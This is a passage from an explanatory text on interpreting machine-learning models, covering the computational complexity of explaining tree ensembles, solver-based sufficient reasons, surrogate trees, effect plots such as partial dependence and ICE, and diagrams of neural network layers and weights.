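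In a forest with two classes, one shortcut is to read only the paths in trees that voted for the winning class. The tests on these paths guarantee the output if they cover more than half the trees, because each of those trees will repeat its vote. But in a forest of 100 trees with six tests on each path, 51 paths can contain 306 tests, and many of the variables in them may be irrelevant. The shortcut can also make a variable seem necessary when different trees form the majority for different inputs. Suppose one tree votes 1 only when $x$ is 1, another votes 1 only when $x$ is 0, and a third always votes 1. The output is always 1, so its reason contains no variables. But if $x$ can vary, only the third tree is certain to vote 1, so someone checking tree by tree would wrongly conclude that $x$ matters.

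Another idea is to merge the forest into one big tree and draw that. The result can be enormous. Imagine 101 one-test trees, each with its own variable, that decide by majority. A single tree that computes the same output can end a path in a "1" leaf only after finding 51 ones, because otherwise the untested variables could still swing the vote. Two inputs that each have exactly 51 ones, in different places, cannot share such a leaf. The merged tree therefore needs at least

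$$\binom{101}{51} \approx 2 \times 10^{29}$$

leaves for the output 1 alone.

Merging a trained forest can also make it much larger. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, used a forest of 50 trees, with 630 nodes in total, that classifies appendicitis patients by seven variables. An earlier method took more than seven minutes to merge this forest into a single decision graph, which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin. The graph had 1,118,961 nodes. Their own method took 0.07 seconds to encode the forest as a circuit of logical "and" and "or" operations with only 1,792 nodes. A program can use the circuit to compute reasons, but a person would find it no easier to read than the forest.

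### How hard it is to compute a reason

If the drawings do not contain the reason, a computer has to work it out. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard that is for five kinds of explanation, called queries. The forest of three one-test trees and the input $(1, 1, 0)$ illustrate all five.

| Query | Task | Answer for the three-tree forest |
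|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Decide whether a given set of values guarantees the output | Yes for $\{x_1, x_2\}$, no for $\{x_1\}$ |
| Smallest change | Decide whether changing at most $d$ variables can alter the output | Yes for $d = 1$, by changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Decide whether at most $d$ values can guarantee the output | Yes for $d = 2$, no for $d = 1$ |
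| Count completions | Find the share of inputs with the given values that get the same output | 3/4 if only $x_1 = 1$ is fixed |
| Shapley values | Give each variable its average effect on the expected output as the variables' values become known in every possible order | 1/3 for $x_1$, 1/3 for $x_2$, −1/6 for $x_3$ |

The Shapley values depend on the assumption that every variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They add up to 1/2, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 1/2. They also give different information from the sufficient reason, since $x_3$ gets a negative score although it is not part of that reason.

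Computer scientists classify such problems by how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. A method is usually considered efficient if it runs in "polynomial time", which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Bassan and colleagues combine their own proofs with earlier results to compare one tree with an ensemble, as follows.

| Query | One decision tree | Ensemble of decision trees |
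|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | polynomial time | #P-hard |

NP contains the yes/no problems in which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, if someone claims that two changes would get an applicant a loan, we can check by running the changed application through the model. coNP contains the problems in which a "no" has such evidence. For example, one applicant with the same fixed values but a different result proves that those values are not a sufficient reason. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems with one search inside another, such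 as looking for a small set of values when testing each candidate set requires searching for a counterexample. #P covers counting solutions instead of finding one.

A single tree is therefore easy to explain by four of the five measures, all except the smallest sufficient reason, while an ensemble of trees is hard to explain by all five.

A construction by Izza and Marques-Silva turns the lender's rule into a forest of three trees. Each of the rule's two alternatives becomes a tree, one testing for a guarantor and the other for income and then record. The third tree has no tests and always votes "approve". An applicant who meets either alternative gets at least two of the three votes, so the forest makes the same decisions as the lender's tree. Ana is rejected by two votes to one. Her sufficient reason combines the missing guarantor from one tree with the blemished record from another, so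 no single tree contains the whole reason.

The same method works for any list of $n$ alternatives, with one tree for each and $n - 1$ trees that always vote 1. It also works for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to yes/no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition lists three ways to satisfy it, as in "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". We use one tree per condition, which votes 1 when the assignment violates that condition, and add the constant trees. The forest outputs 0 exactly when an assignment satisfies every condition, so a fast way to find out whether it ever outputs 0 would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

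Making the trees small does not remove the difficulty, because none of these trees needs more than three tests and four leaves. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five queries remain hard for ensembles of constant-size trees, linear models or neural networks. They attribute the difficulty to the way an ensemble combines its parts.

Using fewer trees makes a reason easier to check. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, inputs can reach at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves. A program can discard the combinations whose tests contradict each other or the fixed values, then check whether any of the rest give a different output. Three trees of depth six have at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations, which a laptop can search quickly, but five hundred such trees have up to about $10^{903}$. For any fixed number of trees, every query except finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial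 time, and so does finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped.

From this, Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if explanations matter. That is good advice for someone who will compute the reasons, but less good for someone who plans to read the trees, because deeper trees slowed down the people in Piltaver and colleagues' study. A few trees may also be too few to predict accurately. When Izza and Marques-Silva tried forests of 30 to 200 trees, 100 gave the best accuracy.

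Linear models behave differently. A linear classifier multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For one such model, checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest one both take polynomial time. With two models, checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change are already hard, and with five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

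The proof for two models uses Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target is 16. One linear model votes "yes" if the chosen numbers add up to at least 16, and another votes "yes" if they add up to at most 16. If both have to agree, the answer is "yes" only when the total is exactly 16, as it is for 3 and 13. Each model is easy to understand alone, but finding out whether the pair can ever answer "yes" means solving Subset Sum, and with many large numbers no known method is fast in every case. The problem is easier when the numbers are small whole numbers, because a program can keep a table of the totals it can reach.

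Explaining an ensemble of neural networks is in principle no harder than explaining a single network, which is already hard. The complexity classes are the same because a computer can quickly merge several networks into one larger network.

### What NP-hardness means since October 2026

If P differs from NP, the NP-hardness results rule out a polynomial-time method that works for every case. They do not prove that exponential time is needed, although people often take "NP-hard" to mean that. P is the class of problems that have polynomial-time methods, and whether it equals NP is still unknown. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that he believes the classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

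The link with exponential time rested on a separate assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that for some constant $c > 0$ every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on problems with $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT problems with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

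$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows with $n$ but is a shrinking fraction of it, so the running time is between polynomial and exponential. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a separate algorithm that also beats exponential time. Both algorithms can count the solutions as well as decide whether any exist. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a proof that explaining ensembles is NP-hard no longer suggests that it takes exponential time.

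The new algorithms apply directly to forests built from 3-SAT problems. They do not speed up Subset Sum, whose best known method still takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, so they do not make the two linear models any easier. The hypothesis also implied that the time needed to find a clique of $k$ people, a group in a network who all know each other, must grow roughly like the size of the network to a power proportional to $k$. Bassan and colleagues link checking reasons for $k$ trees to this problem. Fortnow points out that the claim about cliques could still be true even though it has lost the hypothesis's support.

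None of this speeds up explanations in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical solvers already use.

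### Reasons for real forests

The hardness results concern the worst case. They rely on forests built from 3-SAT problems to be difficult, rather than forests trained to fit data. Marques-Silva warns that many people confuse worst-case difficulty with difficulty in practice. SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic problems, matter here because they often finish quickly on problems that are hard in theory, and they have improved enormously since the 1990s. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it and avoids repeating that combination.

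To explain a forest, a program first translates it into logic. Each path becomes a statement such as "if the arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, Tree 1 votes yes". The heart patient got a "yes", so the program adds the opposite condition, that at least two trees vote "no", and fixes the patient's four values. These statements must contradict each other, and the solver confirms that they do.

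The program can then release the values one at a time. The contradiction remains when weight is free to vary, so weight is not needed, and the same is true of circulation. When chest pain is free to vary, the solver finds a case with two "no" votes, so chest pain has to stay, and so do the blocked arteries. These two remaining values are the sufficient reason. The procedure is similar to removing redundant tests from a single tree, except that each step requires a search through the whole forest.

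Izza and Marques-Silva tested this approach on 32 public datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths between 3 and 8. On a dual-core laptop, explanations took under a second on average for all but three datasets. One of those three, karhunen, has 64 input variables and ten classes. The logical translation of its forest had 36,708 variables and 70,224 conditions, and explanations took 2.78 seconds on average and 14.64 at most. The program was faster than Anchor, a popular method that does not guarantee correct explanations, in 8,438 of 8,746 cases. On average, Anchor took about 14 times as long.

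*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens each value in a reason to the full range that leaves the output unchanged, so "age 34" might become "age between 30 and 41". The forests it tested had 100 trees and depths of up to 10, and the longest run took less than 2.3 minutes. Boosted trees need a different kind of solver because their leaves hold numbers instead of votes. Marques-Silva reports that MaxSAT solvers, which look for the best-scoring solution instead of any solution, can handle them. With some input values fixed, such a solver can search for the input that pushes the total furthest towards the other class. If even that input does not cross the threshold, the fixed values are a sufficient reason.

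These results make it hard to argue that forests of ordinary size cannot be explained exactly, but the 32 datasets had at most 64 input variables, and the forests used Breiman's majority vote instead of scikit-learn's averaging. The solver methods also normally produce one reason at a time, though an output may have many. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) looks for the smallest reasons because they are clearer, but finding them is harder than finding just any reason from which nothing can be dropped.

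Ji and Darwiche compile a forest into a form from which a program can list all the sufficient reasons for an output and all the minimal sets of changes that would reverse it. The size of the smallest of these sets measures how secure a decision is, and it is 1 for Ana's refusal and 2 for Ben's approval. But compiling takes more computation than a single call to a solver, and they acknowledge that solver methods can handle forests with more trees.

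Bassan and colleagues count a model as interpretable if a computer can produce explanations for it efficiently, and they distinguish this from approaches centred on human understanding. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A computer can quickly explain any output of a single tree with thousands of nodes, but nobody could take in the diagram. A diagram of the forest of 101 one-test trees would fill pages, yet one sentence explains the forest completely: the output is 1 if at least 51 of the variables are 1.

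Exact reasons for that forest's output can also be unwieldy. If all 101 variables are 1, any 51 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are about $2 \times 10^{29}$ such reasons. Marques-Silva accepts that exact reasons can be far too large for people to grasp, and describes a compromise in which the fixed values only have to make the output very likely. If the other variables are equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing just 20 variables at 1 keeps the forest's output at 1 about 99% of the time.

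Real variables usually depend on one another, but an exact reason has to hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. It may therefore include variables that matter only for those combinations. Some researchers first infer which combinations are realistic and then compute reasons that have to hold only for those. These reasons can be shorter, but they are only as reliable as the inference about which combinations are realistic.

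## Simplified pictures of complex models and what they leave out

A solver can give an exact reason for one output of a forest, but many people want a picture of the whole model. Nobody can read hundreds of trees, so the picture has to be much smaller than the model. Designers usually group the trees, keep a few rules, fit a simpler model that imitates the forest, or plot the output against one input variable at a time, and each method leaves out different information.

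### Grouping similar trees

Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, sort a forest's trees into clusters and draw the clusters. They treat each path as a rule that allows a range of values for every input variable. If two rules allow the ranges $I_1$ and $I_2$ for the same variable, the distance between the ranges is

$$d = 1 - \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{\max(|I_1|, |I_2|)}.$$

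For example, the age ranges 20 to 60 and 20 to 50 have 30 years in common, and the longer one spans 40, so their distance is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. The distance between two rules is the average of these distances over all the variables. To compare two trees, the program takes each rule in the first tree, finds the closest rule in the second that has the same output, and averages the distances between them. A rule with no counterpart is given a distance of 1.

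Two trees with the same rules have a distance of zero, even if they apply the tests in a different order. But because the measure compares rules, two trees that make the same decisions can have a distance above zero. The two versions of the lender's tree, which test income and the record in opposite orders, agree on every applicant. If "no" is the lower half of a variable's range and "yes" the upper half, the distance between them is 1/12, because they divide the refused applicants differently.

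A standard clustering procedure then groups the trees, and the user sets the minimum size of a cluster with a slider. Each cluster gets two plots. The Feature Plot has a row for each level of the trees, with coloured blocks whose widths show how often the trees test each input variable at that level. For the Rule Plot, the program picks the most typical tree in the cluster and matches every rule in the other trees to the most similar rule in the typical tree. Each column stands for one rule of the typical tree, and the shading is darker where more of the matched rules allow that part of a variable's range. Users can also open the ordinary diagrams of all the trees in a cluster.

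Sondag and colleagues tried this on a forest that sorts glass into six types from nine measurements, with 84% accuracy. In two clusters of trees, every tree tests for barium first, and many classify some of the glass perfectly after a few tests. In another cluster, many trees start with magnesium or sodium and have more complicated rules. The forest therefore has more than one way of classifying glass, which a single ranking of the variables would hide.

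The Feature Plot leaves out the thresholds and the order of tests along any one path. The Rule Plot pools rules from different trees, so a viewer can't use it to count the votes for an output. Users can enter the measurements of one piece of glass to see which rules apply to it, but Sondag and colleagues found it hard to compare those rules across clusters.

Two experts tested the system. Both could find the most important variables and the type of glass that the forest most often got wrong. When they had to work out how the forest recognises headlamp glass, or why it confuses two kinds of window glass, they found several factors but weren't sure they had enough information. Both relied heavily on the ordinary tree diagrams to check their findings, and the less experienced one could not tell how well the clusters represented the forest. They gave the system usability scores of 70 and 82.5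 out of 100, against a typical score of 68, but nobody measured whether the plots helped them predict the forest's outputs.

An earlier display, Neto and Paulovich's Explainable Matrix, has a row for each rule, a column for each input variable, and a condition in each cell. It keeps the content of the rules but runs out of space when there are too many. The income ensemble has up to 32,000 rules, so on a screen 2,000 pixels high, 16 rules would have to share each row of pixels. *RuleExplorer* (2024) is a more scalable matrix for people such as doctors and financial analysts, who get little help from diagrams of a model's architecture.

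Other displays are meant for developers. *Colorful Trees* (Hänsch, Wiesner and colleagues, 2019) draws forests in a botanical style and lets users choose which characteristics of the forest control its appearance. The aim is to spot trees that perform unusually well or badly and then adjust the training settings. This use is sensible and doesn't require the picture to explain any particular output.

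### Keeping ten rules

The ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from the income ensemble are far easier to read than any of these displays. Their program starts by turning every node of every tree into a candidate rule. Because a rule can end at an internal node as well as at a leaf, the program can shorten long paths. It then selects at most $K$ rules and gives each one a new weight by solving

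$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\Big(y_k - \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x_k)\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2,$$

where at most $K$ of the weights $w_j$ can differ from zero. Here $y_k$ is the actual income of household $k$, measured from the average. The value $r_j(x_k)$ is the average outcome of the training cases at node $j$ if the household meets that rule's tests, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures the error and the second discourages large weights. If the program selects a rule, it cannot also select a longer version of it from the same tree.

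The user has to choose $K$, so Liu and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. On a wind dataset, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and barely improved after that. On new households in the income survey, ten rules had an $R^2$ of 0.50, close to the full ensemble's 0.55.

That is a very good result, but the ten rules are a new model. The program fits their weights to actual incomes without using the ensemble's predictions, so it doesn't optimise for agreement with the ensemble about any particular household.

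A simplified model can leave out a whole variable, as it does for the eight imaginary households in the boosting example. The full model has two trees, one for the number of earners and one for children, and its $R^2$ on those households is 0.98. Keeping only the rules about earners lowers it to 0.93, which is the same loss of 0.05. The full model predicts an income of 74 for a two-earner household with children and 86 for one without, while the shorter model predicts 80 for both. Anyone who used the shorter model to explain the full one would wrongly conclude that children make no difference to the full model's predictions.

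On the survey data, the ensemble and the ten rules could also be similarly accurate and still make different predictions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, their predictions would typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations of household income. The simplest solution is to replace the ensemble with the ten rules, if they are accurate enough. If the ensemble stays in use, the rules are better evidence about incomes than about the ensemble.

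### Surrogate trees

A surrogate model imitates the complex model directly, because its training data are that model's outputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built surrogate trees in this way:

1. Estimate how the input variables are distributed in the training data.
2. At each node of the new tree, generate artificial inputs that pass the tests leading to that node.
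3. Run the complex model on these inputs and record its outputs.
4. Choose the test that best separates the outputs, using Gini impurity.

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data at its deeper nodes, but here the complex model can label as many new inputs as needed. The method only requires running the model, so it works for neural networks as well as forests.

The usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity is how often it agrees with the original on inputs that it did not see in training. For a surrogate tree $T$, a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs,

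$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[T(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

For yes/no outputs, Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's "yes" outputs that match the model with the share of the model's "yes" outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Out of a perfect score of 1, their trees scored 0.957 for a forest that classifies breast tumours and 0.842 for a neural network that classifies prostate cancer. For a program that drives a simulated car up a mountain, the tree's action matched the program's 81.3% of the time.

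According to Bastani and colleagues, a surrogate that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it. Fidelity can't establish that, because it compares only outputs. Suppose someone replaces the lender's tree with a surrogate that tests only whether an applicant has a guarantor, and approves those who do. It agrees with the lender in seven of the eight rows of the table, and disagrees only on applicants with a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor. If one applicant in a hundred is like that, the surrogate's fidelity is 99%, even though it never checks income or record.

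The complex model and its surrogate both refuse Ana a loan. The surrogate attributes the refusal to her missing guarantor alone, so someone reading it would advise her not to bother clearing her record, even though a clean record would get her the loan. Comparing the two models' decisions would not expose this mistake, because both refuse her.

A surrogate also depends on chance. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest, which predicts diabetes risk, and compared them in pairs. On average, only 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 artificial inputs per node, and 67% matched with 20,000. With an older method, only 22% and 25% matched. Two analysts could therefore extract noticeably different trees from the same forest, both with good fidelity.

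Even so, the diabetes tree was useful. Of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, 91% could identify which part of the tree applied to a certain group of patients, while only 65% could do the same with a list of rules. Oddly, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a lower risk to those who had been diagnosed with conditions such as a fungal nail infection, which has no known link to diabetes. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes.

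The researchers found the pattern in the surrogate tree, then confirmed that it was present in both the original forest and the data. Within this group, patients with no earlier visits to a doctor had a higher risk than patients with one.

### Trees that copy a forest exactly

Some surrogates match the original model exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turns a forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. The forest's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's output is constant within each box. The algorithm finds the best tree for small regions and combines these solutions into trees for larger ones. The task is NP-hard, as is checking that a tree matches the forest, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

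The experiments applied the method to small forests of ten trees, each with at most three tests on a path. The table gives the average number of leaves for four of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
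| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average of all six datasets | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

The pulsar forest is simpler than it looks, because a single tree with 12 leaves gives the same outputs as its ten trees. The breast cancer forest's ten trees are small enough to draw on one page, but the smallest single tree that reproduces their combined output exactly has 890 leaves.

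Many of those leaves cover cases that never occur, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant, so Vidal and colleagues tried removing every split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree is readable and still agrees with the forest on all the training cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on new ones, so it is again an approximation. Average accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803, although for breast cancer it fell from 0.953 to 0.946.

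An exact tree that is too large to read can still help a program find sufficient reasons, but some forests, like the one with 101 one-test trees, have no exact tree of manageable size. In *Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Hanika and Hirth (2023) instead use lattices, diagrams in which several routes can lead to the same point. These are also large. The full lattice for a toy table of 14 days' weather has 108 points, so Hanika and Hirth draw only selected parts.

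### Plotting one variable at a time

Effect plots ignore the model's structure and show only its behaviour. The best-known kind is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For the first of $p$ input variables, its curve is

$$PD_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_1, X_2, \dots, X_p)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_1, x_{i2}, \dots, x_{ip}).$$

To draw a partial dependence plot, a program sets one input variable to the same value in all $N$ rows of the data, leaves the other variables unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this for other values.

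The average can cancel out real effects. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and both are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average of $X_2$ is 0, so

$$PD_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 X_2] = x_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0,$$

and the same is true for $x_2$. Both plots are flat lines at zero, which suggests that neither input matters. Yet the output ranges from −1 to 1, and nobody can tell even its sign without knowing both inputs. A few values show where the effect goes.

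| Value of $x_2$ | Output at $x_1 = -1$ | Output at $x_1 = 0$ | Output at $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve for each row of the data instead of averaging the curves, and called the results individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. In the example, a row with $x_2 = 0.5$ gives a line with a slope of 0.5, and a row with $x_2 = -1$ gives a line with a slope of −1. The lines form a fan that crosses at zero, so a viewer can see that $x_1$ matters and that its effect depends on something else. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that parallel curves would mean that $x_1$ has the same effect in every case.

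The plots also help with real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a forest to predict house prices in different parts of Boston. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the individual curves rose in some areas and fell in others. When they coloured the curves by number of rooms, they found that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

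Colouring works only if someone picks the right variable, and sometimes no single variable is enough. If the model multiplies three such inputs, each line for $x_1$ has slope $x_2 x_3$. Colouring the lines by whether $x_2$ is positive gives the same mixture of rising and falling lines in both colours, because $x_3$ can have either sign. A partial dependence surface for any two of the inputs is also flat, because the third averages to zero. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that complex interactions make patterns hard to identify even in coloured plots.

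Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose that in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so the two-input model's actual output is $x_1^2$. Partial dependence still combines each value of $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$, including pairs that never occur, and still gives a flat line. Accumulated local effects plots avoid this by averaging the model's slope only over cases that really have the given value, then adding up the slopes. In this example the slope is $x_2$, which equals $x_1$, so the curve is

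$$\int_{-1}^{x_1} z\,dz = \frac{x_1^2 - 1}{2}.$$

This has the right U shape, with half of the effect assigned to each input.

If the model isn't already in use, another option is to choose one that suits the plot. If a model is a product $h_1(x_1)h_2(x_2)$ and the inputs are independent, its partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is $h_1(x_1)$ multiplied by the average of $h_2$. In the earlier example that average was zero, so the curve was zero everywhere. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) builds models from products of functions that are always positive, so the average can't be zero and the plot of each product keeps the shape of the factor being plotted.

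### An insurer's fraud dashboards

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) describe dashboards they designed for a model that looked for fraud in sick leave insurance at the Dutch insurer Achmea. They showed the dashboards to five of the company's fraud experts, who otherwise got only a score from the model for each policy. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, with about 1.3 million decisions in total. It was trained on about 40,000 policies with 49 input variables, and only 129 of those policies were labelled as fraudulent.

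One dashboard listed the input variables with their estimated contributions to the score and their partial dependence curves. The other showed a few simplified rules that applied to the policy in question, along with how faithful they were to the model. The experts liked both dashboards and thought they would speed up their work, but preferred the rules. They were less keen on the partial dependence curves, most of which were almost flat.

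The curves were flat even when the program drew them for a single policy, without averaging. Collaris and colleagues explain that the model relied on many variables in combination, and no single one had much effect. Ben's curves are flat for the same reason. He has a guarantor, a steady income and a clean record, and his loan would still be approved if he lost any one of them, but he would be refused if he had none of them. A curve that changes one variable at a time can't show a contrastive explanation that involves two.

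More worryingly, the three techniques disagreed. The variables with the highest contributions did not have the most varied curves, and the most important rules used a third set of variables. Neither the fraud experts nor the company's data scientists questioned the explanations, even when the researchers provoked them to. The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. The study was small and did not measure whether the dashboards improved anyone's decisions.

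### Whether an approximation can be an explanation

Some critics would not use such pictures for important decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, people could use it instead of the original; otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has no good reason to trust it.

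Rudin adds that a second model can agree with the first while using different variables. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the United States both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well by using race. A defendant might then hear that the model predicted his rearrest because he is black, which would be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that many US courts use. She would prefer to call surrogates "summaries of predictions".

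Rudin's argument is sound for surrogates, but not every explanation is a surrogate. Ana's sufficient reason explains exactly why the lender refused her, without reproducing the rest of the lender's model. Rudin's argument applies better to exact copies such as the 12-leaf pulsar tree, because anyone who has the tree has little reason to keep the forest.

Rudin advises using an interpretable model from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. She also says that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tables of meaningful variables. The income survey supports this only in part. Ten rules did nearly as well as the ensemble, but they were extracted from it, and the four-leaf tree did much worse.

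Defenders of approximations reply that they can be useful without being completely accurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientists' idealised models and points out that an interpretable model is itself only an approximation of the world. But the comparison misses that the lender's tree is still the real basis for Ana's refusal even if it is wrong about who will repay, whereas a mistake in a surrogate is a mistake about why she was refused.

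*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes a stronger case by naming particular purposes for explanations and citing experiments. In one, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had heat maps. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a misleading correlation, so an explanation that helps with one of these tasks isn't necessarily safe to use for another.

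A more faithful explanation would not have corrected the fraud experts' belief that they were looking at causes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the world produces the outcomes. Accuracy is a measure of how well the model's predictions match what happens, and fidelity is a measure of how well the explanation matches the model. Neither is a test of whether the model reproduces the process behind the outcomes. An explanation can suggest a hypothesis about that process, such as the physician's idea about visits to the doctor, but testing it requires evidence from outside the model.

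## What diagrams of a deep network's layers, weights and activations show

The units inside a neural network have no labels, unlike the nodes in a forest, which each have a test that a person can read, such as whether an applicant has a guarantor. Drawings of networks range in detail from a chart of the layers to a plot of the numbers that one input produces. A more detailed drawing contains more of the model, but the viewer has to do more work to find out what its parts mean.

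### Architecture graphs

The simplest diagram is a flow chart of the layers. Netron, a free program, opens a saved model and draws each operation as a box, with arrows for the numbers passed between operations. A viewer can check the order and size of the layers and look up their parameters.

Ordinary training changes a network's weights but not its layers or connections, so a graph of the layers and connections is the same before and after training and can't show what the network learned. For example, hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) described the architecture of Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, before the weights were public. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

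The graph is good for finding wiring errors. Athreya and Rosen (2025) point out in *HOLE* that layers which only take weighted sums are equivalent to a single layer unless a non-linear function separates them. If one layer computes $2x + 1$ and the next computes $3z + 4$, the pair computes $6x + 7$, which one layer could do. A programmer who forgets the non-linear function gets no error message, and the network still trains, but the missing box is easy to spot in the graph.

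Teachers also use network diagrams, often animated ones. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) describe NeuroViz, a tool that animates the training of a small network. Green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry error signals back, and each weight changes when the error signal arrives. They asked 31 graduate students to try NeuroViz and six other tools for five to seven minutes each. NeuroViz scored 81 out of 100 for usability, and Netron, which does not show training, scored 60. Over 70% of the students said the visualisations had substantially increased their perception of transparency. The study did not test whether students could predict what a network would do, so the scores are good evidence that they liked the tool but not that they understood networks better.

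### Weights

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it controls a stairway light with a switch at each end, and the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Two hidden units and an output are enough:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

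Each hidden unit adds its inputs, each with a weight of 1, and then applies ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero.

| First switch | Second switch | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | off |

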